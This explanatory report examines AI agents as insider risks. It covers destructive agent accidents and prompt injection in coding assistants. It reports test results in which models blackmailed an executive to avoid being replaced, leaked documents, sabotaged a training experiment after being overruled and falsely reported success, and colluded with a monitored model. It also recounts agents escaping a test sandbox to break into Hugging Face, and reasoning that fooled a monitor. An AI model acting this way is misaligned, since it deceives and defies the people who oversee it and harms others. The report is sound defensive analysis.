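Similar reports continued after PocketOS. Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. In September, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files from a developer's computer in 103 seconds (TechRadar, *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*). SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* traces the loss to junctions, which are folders that point to another location. A command to clear one folder can follow a junction and delete files elsewhere.

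A more damaging case in October is too uncertain to count as an agent accident, because it may not have involved an agent. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported, from unnamed sources, that a production company had let an AI agent into the server holding a finished season of *The Challenge Sverige* and that the agent had deleted it. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) puts the loss at many hundreds of days' work. The broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed only a technical breakdown and said it did not know of any AI involvement. After an investigation it blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 explicitly denied that a rogue agent was responsible. The newspaper and the broadcaster agree that the edited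 season is gone. The raw footage survived, but a backup failed, and *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reports that the premiere has moved to 2027.

In November, far larger outages hit US banks, airlines, Microsoft services and a National Security Agency network. AI played a part in some of them, but apparently not through agents misusing their access. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, reports that bank executives and agency officials told Congress the failures were caused by updates that organisations were rushing out to fix security flaws found by AI. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, gives the same explanation.

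### How often such accidents happen

Nobody can calculate a reliable accident rate from cases like these. The largest public count comes from Cyera, a data-security vendor. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. They sorted the reports with an AI model, reviewed the results by hand, and counted 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, 188 of which involved no outside attacker. They classed 65 incidents as deletions or destruction of code.

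These numbers should be read with some caution. The report's three categories of damage add up to 218 incidents, which matches neither total, and it does not explain the difference. "Verified" also evidently does not mean that the researchers settled what happened. The report's summary of PocketOS still describes some data as permanently lost, a month after Railway and Crane reported its recovery, and it repeats the claim of two AWS outages without mentioning Amazon's denial.

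Other counts use different definitions and produce very different totals. Chandler, in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, which identified 698 cases of AI systems taking covert, deceptive or unrequested actions between October 2025 and March 2026. That is twice Cyera's verified total in less than a fifth of the time. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, commissioned a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. In that survey, 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year, and 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. An "incident" in a survey can be anything from a minor error corrected at once to a lost database.

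Outsiders can count only the accidents that become public. The public learned about the AWS and Meta accidents because employees or internal documents reached journalists, and about the PocketOS accident because its founder wrote a post about it. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the post was viewed more than 6.8 million times. The Stack observes that AWS publishes a full public report on only about one incident a year. Halamish and Tokarev expect companies to keep quiet about accidents they repair quickly, and some companies may never notice that an agent caused the damage. News coverage can also exaggerate the share of accidents that agents cause, because it rarely includes an engineer who deletes a folder by mistake but often includes an agent that does the same. The Swedish case shows that a report can readily blame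 AI before anyone has established the cause.

Calculating an accident rate requires the number of tasks that agents performed, which even a complete list of accidents would not provide. Cyera found only 27 public cases from January to November 2025 and then a steep rise from December, which it links to the spread of coding assistants in companies. More use alone could produce such a rise. If, for illustration, one agent session in 100,000 caused serious damage, the 1.1 million sessions that GenAI.mil recorded in under five weeks would have produced about 11 accidents. Doubling the sessions would double the accidents even if the agents had become no more dangerous. A fair comparison between agents and people would also require the accident rate of people doing the same work by hand, which none of these counts provides.

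## Deliberate misuse by employees with agents

The employees in these accidents wanted their agents to do ordinary work, but an employee who means harm can direct the same kind of agent through the same account. There is little public evidence of employees doing this. In the best-documented case, a fired contractor asked an AI tool questions but deleted the databases himself. Concern about agents in particular therefore rests mainly on reasoning about how they could help such an employee, with some support from a security company's test and from outsiders' use of agents.

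### What an agent could add

The simplest kinds of misuse have never been limited by skill, since anyone can forward an email or photograph a screen. A sales analyst who has accepted a job with a competitor can already export all 40,000 customer records. A coding assistant could supply the skill for something more elaborate, such as ranking the customers by profit, which might require a program that combines the customer database with payment records from another system. The analyst's request need not reveal that they are about to leave.

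Many insiders also don't know where the valuable material is. Organisations often let employees open far more files than they know about, perhaps because somebody shared a folder with the whole company. The analyst might have permission to read the plans for an unannounced merger but never come across them. An agent that can search email, shared folders and business software together could find the plans from a rough description.

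Agents save the most time on work that involves a lot of reading. An analyst who needed 30 seconds to judge each of 40,000 customer records would take about 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. An agent could plausibly get through them unattended in a day or two. Agents save much less time on sabotage, because a person with permission to delete a database can often do it with one short command.

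Before agents, a thief with eight weeks of reading to do might have needed helpers, any of whom could refuse, ask for a share or tell a manager. An agent can do the helpers' work, but if the company requires a second employee to approve large exports, the analyst still needs that approval or a stray credential like the token the agent found at PocketOS. Agents therefore weaken protections that depend on a job being too big for one person, but rules that require two people's consent remain mostly effective.

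### The Akhter case

Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a Washington software contractor that served more than 45 US federal agencies and stored data for some of them. CyberScoop's *Twins with hacking history charged in insider data breach* identifies the company as Opexus, based on earlier Bloomberg reporting. Both brothers had gone to prison after pleading guilty in 2015 to wire fraud and hacking conspiracies. According to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, the company fired them in an online meeting on 18 February 2025 after it discovered Sohaib's conviction. It cut off Sohaib's access at about the same time, but Muneeb was still connected.

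The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives approximate times for what happened next.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4.50 pm | The company disables Sohaib's account |
| 4.55 pm | Sohaib tries to connect and fails; Muneeb tells him that his own connection still works |
| 4.56 pm | Muneeb locks other users out of a government database and deletes it |
| 4.58 pm | Muneeb deletes a Department of Homeland Security database |
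| 4.59 pm | Muneeb asks an AI tool how to clear a database server's logs after deleting databases |
| 5.14 pm | Sohaib says the authorities will "probably raid this place" |
| 5.44 pm | Muneeb asks an AI tool how to clear the logs on a Windows server |
| 5.52 pm | The deletions end, at about 96 databases |
| 6.22 to 6.28 pm | Muneeb copies about 1,805 files belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to a USB drive |

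Muneeb, not the AI tool, issued the deletion commands, and both of his questions to the tool in the timeline are about concealment. The indictment also alleges, without giving examples, that the brothers turned to an AI tool when they did not know the database commands they needed, so its help may have gone beyond advice on logs. The timeline includes the questions but not the answers, so it is unclear how useful the advice was, although the indictment says the brothers did delete event logs.

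The brothers needed little help with the destruction, whatever the tool contributed. Muneeb had deleted two databases before he asked the first of those questions, and according to the indictment he later wrote his own scripts to try stolen passwords on a hotel chain's website. Ninety-six databases in 56 minutes is about one every 35 seconds. An agent might have worked faster, but no one at the company stopped the deletions even at that speed. The decisive factor was a connection that still worked after the company had fired its user, which is a problem of removing access when staff leave.

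An agent could have replaced an accomplice in one part of this case but not in another. On 1 February, before the firing, Muneeb asked his brother for the password of someone who had filed a complaint with the EEOC. Sohaib found it in the commission's database and gave it to him, and it was later used to break into that person's email. An agent with access to the same database could have run the same search. On the afternoon of the deletions, however, Sohaib had no working account, and advice from an AI tool would not have given him one.

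The Record's *Virginia brothers charged with hacking, deleting federal databases holding FOIA info*, citing Bloomberg, reports that certain agencies permanently lost all freedom-of-information requests (public requests for government records) from 14 to 18 February. A co-conspirator wiped both brothers' company laptops three days later to conceal what had happened, but the prosecution's timeline still includes the questions to the AI tool. Ars Technica's *Fired hacker twins forget to end Teams recording, capture own crimes* (2026) reports that the brothers had also left a video meeting recording, which would explain why the indictment can quote their conversation.

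Inspectors general from the agencies concerned did much of the investigation, which the FBI did not lead, and the brothers were arrested in December 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases*. Both signed plea agreements on 15 April 2026. The judge accepted Muneeb's plea and then questioned Sohaib, who backed out when asked whether he was pleading guilty by his own choice, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). The judge later let prosecutors use the statement of facts that Sohaib had signed. On 7 May a jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of firearms, which together carry a maximum of 21 years in prison.

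Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a sentence for either brother. The court had scheduled Sohaib's sentencing for 9 September. The Justice Department's page for victims, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, was last updated in July and lists the next sentencing hearing as 16 December, but not which brother it is for. None of these offences requires proof of AI use, so the convictions do not establish how much the tool helped.

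### A test of data theft through a desktop agent

In June 2026, CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat* reported a test that comes closer to the sales analyst's situation. DTEX, which sells software for detecting insider risk, ran the test with Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with the files, browser and applications on a user's computer. Its Dispatch feature lets the user send the agent instructions from a phone.

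DTEX's *Detecting Claude Cowork Insider Threat Activity* describes two simulations. In one, which took 24 minutes, the agent opened the customer database Salesforce in a browser where the user was already signed in. It had Salesforce's AI agent summarise the sales the company was at risk of losing, then pasted the summary into a draft email. In the other, which took 10 minutes, the agent packed selected files into an archive and sent it through the Cowork app to Anthropic's servers. The agent needed only the access it inherited from the user, and CyberScoop reports that the researchers used simple, single prompts and exploited no software flaw.

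Neither simulation was a complete theft. The email remained a draft, and DTEX says it did not attempt every stage because it already knew that some of the remaining steps were possible. It concludes that agents directed from a phone can find, collect and remove data and cover their tracks in under half an hour, although neither simulation it describes includes covering tracks.

The test is weak evidence about speed, because DTEX did not time a person doing the same tasks. An employee who knows Salesforce could probably copy a summary into an email in much less than 24 minutes. Alex Desmond, DTEX's director of insider threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that attacks which now take 10 to 30 minutes took "a couple of hours" six months earlier, but the company's write-up contains no earlier measurement.

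The simulations show more about the effort misuse takes than about the skill, since most office workers can already copy a summary and pack up files. A short message from a phone started the whole sequence, and the employee could have been on a train while the agent worked. Someone who would not stay late to go through folders might still send one message. DTEX has a commercial interest in the subject, and its first recommendation is to install its own product.

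### What outsiders' use of agents suggests about skill

Better evidence on skill comes from outsiders. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a novice breached 14 companies while the agents did the legwork. If vague prompts were enough for that, a resentful employee with no technical training could presumably achieve a good deal from the inside. But the novice left "a few gaping holes in his work", and one success doesn't show how many others tried and failed.

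A wider study by the networking company Cisco, which examined hackers' conversations with AI models, found less benefit for beginners. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the models helped sophisticated hackers considerably, for example in automating the search for unknown software flaws. Novices could create attack tools but struggled to get much further. On this evidence, agents may add most to the abilities of employees who are already dangerous, such as a disgruntled system administrator.

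Neither finding fully applies to insiders. An outsider has to break in first, whereas an employee already has a working account and some idea of how the business runs, so an unskilled employee might get further with an agent than an unskilled outsider would. Sloppy work is also riskier for employees, because their employer knows their names and home addresses. An outsider who leaves traces may be anonymous or in another country.

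North Korean IT workers combine features of both groups. CyberScoop reports that Western technology companies have been inundated with applicants who secretly work for the North Korean government. Their salaries help the government evade sanctions and fund its nuclear programme, and their jobs give them the chance to steal data. Desmond argues that giving such a worker AI tools makes the theft easier, though DTEX's simulations did not test this. Agents could also do enough of these workers' daily programming to satisfy a manager. Recruits who would once have failed at the job could then keep it, which would increase the number of malicious insiders.

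### How many employees could act

An invented example shows why skill matters for some kinds of misuse and not for others. Suppose that a company has 10,000 employees and that 10 of them are willing to harm it. The number who can act is:

employees × share who are willing × share of the willing who have the skill

Suppose 10 of an organisation's 10,000 employees are willing to do harm, and 1 in 10 of them has the skill for sabotage that requires programming. Then one person can carry it out. If agents raise the share with enough skill to 6 in 10, six people can. Agents don't change the number who can copy files, because copying takes so little skill that all 10 could already do it.

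A company worried mainly about stolen customer lists should therefore expect agents to affect how much data each thief takes, and how well they choose it, more than the number of thieves. It has more reason to expect new culprits if it worries about sabotage of its software. Most of them would be employees it had never thought capable of sabotage, such as accounts clerks or recruiters.

The sixfold increase depends on the assumed figures, and the other factors could also change. If models refused to help two of the five newly capable employees, four people could act instead of six. If the ease of using an agent tempted another 10 employees, 12 could act. If visible monitoring deterred half of the original 10, three could act. Nobody has measured these shares in a real company, so the example cannot predict the number of incidents.

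On the same figures, the need for a helper used to give the company considerable protection. Suppose each of the 10 has 20 close colleagues. Only nine of the other 9,999 employees are willing, so the chance that the 20 include a willing helper is a little under 2%. On average, fewer than one of the 10 would have such a colleague, and approaching the wrong one could lead to a report to the security team. If an agent can do the helper's work, all 10 can go ahead alone. The calculation assumes that willing employees are scattered at random, but friends and relatives can share a grievance, as the Akhters did, so some employees could already find a helper easily.

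### Insiders at AI companies

AI companies face the same risks as other employers, and some that come from the models they build. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) explains why and proposes what developers should tell regulators about the models that staff use internally. It separates insider risk into means, motive and opportunity.

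Employees of AI companies have greater means for misuse because they can use models that the public cannot. Developers typically use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before release. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before launching it, and Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Some staff can also use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of public models and are used for purposes such as testing a model's capabilities. These versions are not trained to refuse requests, so a few employees may be able to get help with an attack that a public model might refuse.

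The opportunities are greater as well. Internal models, and the employees who use them, often have access to the code, the security controls and the systems that train and test new models. An insider could use this access to corrupt the next model's training data, which might be hard to detect and could also affect later models. The models are also worth stealing, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it without the developer's safeguards. Delaney and colleagues add the possibility of catastrophic misuse, such as an employee using an internal model to help develop a biological weapon.

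At such a company, agents would probably have less effect on the number of capable insiders than on how much harm each could do. Many employees are engineers, so perhaps 8 in 10 willing insiders already have the skill that 1 in 10 had in the earlier example. Raising that to 9 in 10 would add only one person. Motives may also differ, because foreign governments have a reason to recruit employees or place their own people in the company.

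According to Delaney and colleagues, leading developers concede that they cannot yet stop the most capable insiders. They quote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which says that defending against sophisticated insiders requires "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The guide therefore asks companies to report how many people can use each internal model, how many can use versions with reduced safety filters, and whether the company logs and checks what they do. It also asks for tests of how much an internal model adds to what an insider could do with public models. If it adds very little, the insider's special access matters less, though theft of the model would still be a concern.

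Some laws already cover this. California and New York require the largest developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to protect against insider threats. The laws let companies decide much of what they report. Delaney and colleagues recommend giving regulators details about insiders in confidence, since publishing a list of defences could help the people those defences are meant to stop, but outsiders then cannot judge how well the defences work.

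CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* (2026) reports that the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer in October on suspicion of hiding a recorder in a company conference room. These are allegations, and it has not been established that an AI tool played any part. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers see the case as a reason for AI companies to tighten employees' access to sensitive information.

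File permissions could make it harder for a spy to prepare to record a conversation, though they would not stop a hidden recorder from picking it up. Someone choosing where to put a recorder needs to know which meetings matter and where they take place, and a workplace assistant connected to calendars and room bookings could provide both. Employees ask for this information every day to arrange meetings, so a company could hardly treat each request as suspicious, but it could limit whose calendars the assistant searches for each employee.

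### What holds misuse back

Model refusals are probably the weakest restraint on an insider. In Cisco's study, hackers whose requests a model had refused often got it to comply simply by claiming that they had authorisation. An employee can make the same claim more convincingly because it is often partly true, as when an analyst is authorised to work with a customer list. Developers cannot easily fix this by making models stricter, since models "have to actually support people" who look for security flaws for a living, as Cisco's Nick Biasini told Axios.

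Refusals also depend on the request looking harmful. A request to find every customer whose contract expires soon is routine in a sales department, and it is theft only because of what the analyst plans to do with the list. Even Muneeb Akhter's question about clearing logs could come from an administrator with a legitimate reason. A model is more likely to recognise a request for help with a weapon or an attack on another company. Refusals are therefore likely to prevent more of the extreme misuse that concerns AI companies than of the ordinary data theft that concerns other organisations, unless the insider has a version of the model without safety filters.

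Fear of being caught should be a stronger restraint, because an agent can leave more evidence than a person does, including records of the prompt, the agent's steps and the changes it made. DTEX calls agent activity "highly observable", although it is referring to activity observed through its own product. In its simulations, the monitoring software could not capture the prompts sent from the phone, but it recorded what the agent then did on the computer.

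However, many organisations may not keep such records, which could make employees more willing to misuse agents. CyberScoop points out that without a log of prompts, a company may be unable to tell whether a leak came from a malicious instruction or an agent's error. An employee could then blame the agent, and a manager might well believe them after the accidents at PocketOS and elsewhere.

Fear also deters people less when they have little left to lose. Eighteen minutes after the first deletion, Sohaib Akhter predicted a raid, but his brother Muneeb kept deleting databases for another 38 minutes. Federal agents searched Sohaib's home in March 2025, but according to the indictment, Muneeb was still using stolen passwords to get into other people's accounts that December. Both brothers had been to prison for similar offences and had just lost their jobs, so they are a poor guide to how an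 ordinary employee would weigh the risk.

The scarcity of willing insiders probably prevents more harm than refusals or fear. In the example, 9,990 of the 10,000 employees would not harm the company even if an agent made it easy. But no one knows the true proportion of willing employees. The CERT researchers' collection of incidents cannot supply it, because it does not count employees who had similar access and did no harm. Willingness also changes when people lose their jobs, fall into debt or come under pressure from a foreign government. Delaney and colleagues warn that even excellent vetting would miss some people working for foreign governments.

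Few employees are willing to harm their employer, which keeps attempts rare but doesn't limit the damage from each one. If an agent lets one employee steal in a weekend what once took a group of people months, a company can lose much more to each willing insider, even if there are no more of them than before. Tighter permissions and a second person's approval for the most damaging actions reduce that loss without requiring the company to guess which employees are willing.

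## Agents that act on an outsider's instructions or against their user's

An employee's AI agent can do harm even when the employee means none. An outsider may plant instructions in material the agent reads, which is called prompt injection, or the agent may act against its user's wishes with no outsider involved. The agent is then pursuing an outsider's purpose or one that nobody gave it, whereas in the accidents at PocketOS and elsewhere the agents were working towards what their users wanted. Prompt injection is the better documented danger, while most of the evidence about agents that defy their users comes from tests.

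### Instructions hidden in outside material

A language model takes in the user's request, the company's rules and a customer's comment as one stream of tokens, or short pieces of text. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* that nothing in the stream reliably separates trusted instructions from untrusted material. An attacker can therefore phrase a planted instruction so that it looks like a normal part of the job.

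Text containing an outsider's instructions might make a simple chatbot give a misleading answer, which the user could ignore. An agent can turn the same text into commands that run with its user's permissions. The attacker does not need the employee's password, so stronger sign-in checks do not help.

Liu and colleagues study programmers' tools, which often load project templates and files of coding rules from the internet. But the problem extends to ordinary office work. They describe a flaw that could let one unread message take over an agent summarising an inbox or a public chat channel.

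The researchers wrote 314 hidden instructions based on 70 attack techniques from a public catalogue. They planted them in files of coding rules, gave the coding assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot routine programming tasks, and recorded which commands the assistants ran. The attacks succeeded between 41% and 84% of the time, and the programming language made little difference. These rates come from 2025 versions of the products, so they are a poor guide to current versions.

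The test also started with the harmful file already in place, so it did not measure how often employees encounter one. Liu and colleagues cite a scan by the security company Snyk of 3,984 "skills", files that teach an agent how to do a task. Snyk found critical security problems in 13.4% of them. Not all of those problems were hidden instructions. Anyone with a week-old account could publish a skill, and nobody reviewed it for security.

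In the test, an assistant given a planted instruction to find stored credentials began with a slow search of the whole computer, then narrowed it to a more likely place. Insiders have traditionally had the advantage of knowing where an organisation keeps things, but an outsider who hijacks an agent can leave the searching to the agent.

Existing safeguards help less than they appear to. Liu and colleagues list flaws in several products that let an attack run before the user saw a warning, or let hidden text switch off the permission prompts. Blocking an assistant from running commands did not fully prevent attacks, because the assistant could write the harmful step into a program that the developer ran later. Filters catch some suspicious instructions, but attackers can reword them.

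An organisation should therefore assume that any agent that reads outside material will sometimes follow instructions in it, and should limit the harm the agent could then do. The outsider can steal the sales analyst's customer list through a comment on the company's website only if the agent reads the comments, can open the whole list and can send it somewhere. An agent that only tidies records doesn't need to send anything, so removing its email tool and web access would block the most direct route.

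### Whether a model counts as an insider

A memorandum by Pistillo and colleagues, published by Apollo Research with the AI Policy Network in June 2026, argues that AI models already fit the US government's definitions of insider risk. Those definitions require authorised access and harm, but not intent. Models now have the access, since the US military runs them on classified networks and GenAI.mil has more than 1.3 million users. In tests, models have also taken actions that would cause harm in a real agency. If a model secretly passed classified information to a journalist, for example, that would be a leak under the Department of War's definition.

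Most government programmes cover only people, so an agency could have a detailed procedure for a clerk who behaves strangely and none for an agent that reads the same files. The memorandum proposes testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that still work if testing and monitoring fail. It also proposes that agencies specify which behaviour would lead them to revoke a model's access.

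The argument from the definitions is sound, and it holds even if models are not misaligned, despite the memorandum's title, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*. The definitions include unwitting harm, so a hijacked or merely mistaken agent would also qualify, whether or not models have goals of their own. The claim that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people goes too far. The damage may look the same, but some of the measures that prevent it in people do not work on software. Pistillo and colleagues themselves caution that misbehaviour in adversarial tests does not mean models will behave that way at work. Apollo Research also tests models for this kind of behaviour, so it has an interest in the first recommendation.

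### The 2025 blackmail experiment

The best-known of these tests is Anthropic's "agentic misalignment" experiment, published in June 2025. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes how the researchers put 16 models from several developers to work as email agents in a fictional company. In the main scenario, the agent found emails showing that an executive called Kyle planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair. A Claude model wrote, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

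Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. According to Salib, rates were high even when the agent had no assigned goal and its replacement would share its aims. In control runs without the threat, no model blackmailed anyone.

In another scenario, closer to ordinary office life, the agent's instructions included a goal such as promoting American industry. The company then adopted a conflicting strategy, and an apparent competitor asked for confidential plans. Nobody threatened to replace the agent. All 16 models leaked documents, at rates ranging from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 99% or 100% for several others.

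Critics objected that the blackmail scenario was contrived. It presented a scandal alongside a threat and, in some versions, included emails in which colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, so a model might just have continued the story the emails suggested. The researchers conceded that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", as Nolan reports, and that real workplaces offer more alternatives. Their defenders reply that the scenario was meant to test whether safety training could fail when nobody had asked for harm, and that a well-trained model should refuse to blackmail people even in an artificial dilemma. Salib adds that models misbehaved less when they suspected a test, so the artificial setting may have lowered the rates of misbehaviour.

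Both sides have a point, because the experiment measured only one of the two quantities that matter to an employer:

blackmail attempts per session = share of sessions with such a dilemma × share of those in which the model resorts to blackmail

If the dilemma arose in one session in ten million, even a model that chose blackmail in 96% of such cases would attempt it only about once in ten million sessions. The leak scenario deserves more attention from employers, since an agent's instructions could easily conflict with its company's current policy.

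### What later models did

Newer models do much better on the original test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, from May 2026, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in it. The company attributes the earlier failures mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. In one experiment, training a model on examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced its misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained why the behaviour was good, the rate fell to 3%. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated two of the 2025 scenarios and found that every model clearly refused to leak files to a competitor. It calls for harder and less public tests.

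A model can pass a familiar test and still misbehave in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test after training on similar invented scenarios, but Anthropic found that it misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. Some of its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognising the test.

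Lynch and colleagues also looked for new failures. In one simulation, the project lead at an AI company had overruled an agent's objection to a training experiment. As the agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced a necessary file with a blank version, reported that the run had succeeded, and admitted the change only when asked directly. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, in a single run. Many of the others blocked or altered the work without permission but told the team.

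In a second simulation, an agent had reason to believe that its company was misreporting a safety result. Models sent confidential information outside the company in only 9 of 260 runs. In a third, a company founder was hiding from his investors a payment to himself. In one run, GPT-5.5 wrote to the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop acting. Some employers might welcome such a warning, but an agent that has misread the accounts could report an innocent person.

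The researchers searched until they found failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so their figures cannot be used to rank the models or predict how often such failures happen at work. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro generated text suggesting that the sabotage scenario might be a test. Lynch and colleagues also cite a case outside the laboratory, in which an agent published a personal attack on a software volunteer who had rejected its code.

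### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the isolated computers on which the company was testing their hacking abilities. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity.

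In the test, ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Agents that got stuck left notes for one another in an internal service for downloading software. They also used the service to get onto the internet and look for solutions. Using previously unknown software flaws and credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, they ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

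Only the agents' conduct inside OpenAI resembles an insider threat, because there they had permission to use the download service and misused it. At Hugging Face they were intruders. The agents were still trying to pass the test, so they were pursuing their assigned goal by forbidden means rather than carrying out a plan of their own.

One exchange resembles prompt injection, although no outsider was involved. An agent paused after noting that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission and continued. Like a hijacked office agent, it had accepted an instruction from a source with no authority to give one. Companies that let agents pass work to each other could have the same problem.

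An office deployment differs from this test in important ways. OpenAI had told the agents to attack software, switched off safeguards that its customers' products use, and set some tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, it found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. This is the company's own measurement, but an agent preparing invoices would plausibly have much less occasion to attack anything.

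The incident is still relevant to offices despite this difference. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports evidence that OpenAI's training had inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour, and behaviour learned in training can reappear in other work. However, OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its own models broke into real systems during hacking tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It went ahead much less often in reruns with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Claude Mythos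 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. Clear limits in an agent's instructions are therefore worth writing, but some models follow them less dependably than others. Anthropic considers such break-ins unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

### How far the comparison with people goes

Motive helps little in predicting what an agent will do. An employer can notice that an employee has debts, a grievance or a job offer from a competitor, but when someone hijacks an agent, the motive is that of an outsider whom the company may never identify. When an agent acts against its user with no outsider involved, its situation may be more useful to examine than its motive. In the 2025 experiment, the same models that resorted to blackmail under threat did not do so in the control runs.

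In the earlier example, 10 of 10,000 employees were willing to harm their company. But if all 10,000 use agents built on the same model, every agent has that model's weaknesses, and one planted sentence might work on many of them. Agents built on the same model do not always behave alike, however. Some of OpenAI's agents found the message board, described the activity on it as unethical and refused to join in.

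Of the controls used against human insiders, deterrence works least well on AI agents. An agent has no salary to lose and cannot go to prison, and in 2025 experiments, models behaved worse when threatened with replacement. A company can still deter the outsider who plants an instruction, but no better than it can deter any other anonymous hacker.

Vetting works partly for AI models, as it does for employees. A company can test a model on the same temptation a thousand times, which it can't do with a job applicant. But Anthropic concedes that its pre-release checks did not reveal the risk of misconduct as severe as that in its four incidents. When it later simulated one of these incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Models also need new tests with each version, whereas employees change little from month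 to month.

Limits on access work much better, because a system that blocks the export of a customer list does so whatever the reason for the request. In one run of the simulation of the misreported safety result, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. The model could read a channel shared with other companies but not post there. It then gave a hesitant junior employee the evidence, described how she could raise the matter outside the company, and drafted the question that she posted in the channel. An AI model played the employee, so the run does not show that a real person would have agreed. But an agent may be able to get around access limits by persuading a colleague to act for it.

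Monitoring also works well on agents, and is in one way easier than with human insiders because many agents write out their reasoning as they work. OpenAI says its system for checking this reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the company had not switched it on for those tests. However, the reasoning can mislead a monitor. Mythos 5 claimed so often to be in a simulation that one of Anthropic's AI monitors accepted the claim and missed the incident.

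An AI monitor may also side with the agent it monitors. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label records in which another model had refused an order on ethical grounds. They told the models that developers would use the correct label to train such refusals away. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time. Stricter instructions cut this to 7%, mostly because the model then declined to give a label.

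An accurate alert helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. In late May, about six weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. The managers who led the first security response in early July did not know the board existed, and the tests resumed.

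## Choosing whose credentials an agent uses

How well access limits restrict an agent depends on the account it uses. An organisation can let the agent use the employee's own account. It can have several agents share a service account, which is an account made for software. Or it can give the agent its own identity and have the employee delegate permission to it for a particular task.

### What each arrangement allows and records

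| | Employee's account | Shared service account | Own identity, delegated permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| What systems allow | Everything the employee may do | Everything that any agent on the account needs | Only what the employee may do and the task needs |
| What the audit log records | The employee | The service account | The agent and the employee it acted for |
| When the employee leaves | Disabling the account blocks new sign-ins, but existing keys and tokens may still work | Nothing changes, and the employee may still have the key | The agent can get no new tokens for that employee, and its last one soon expires |

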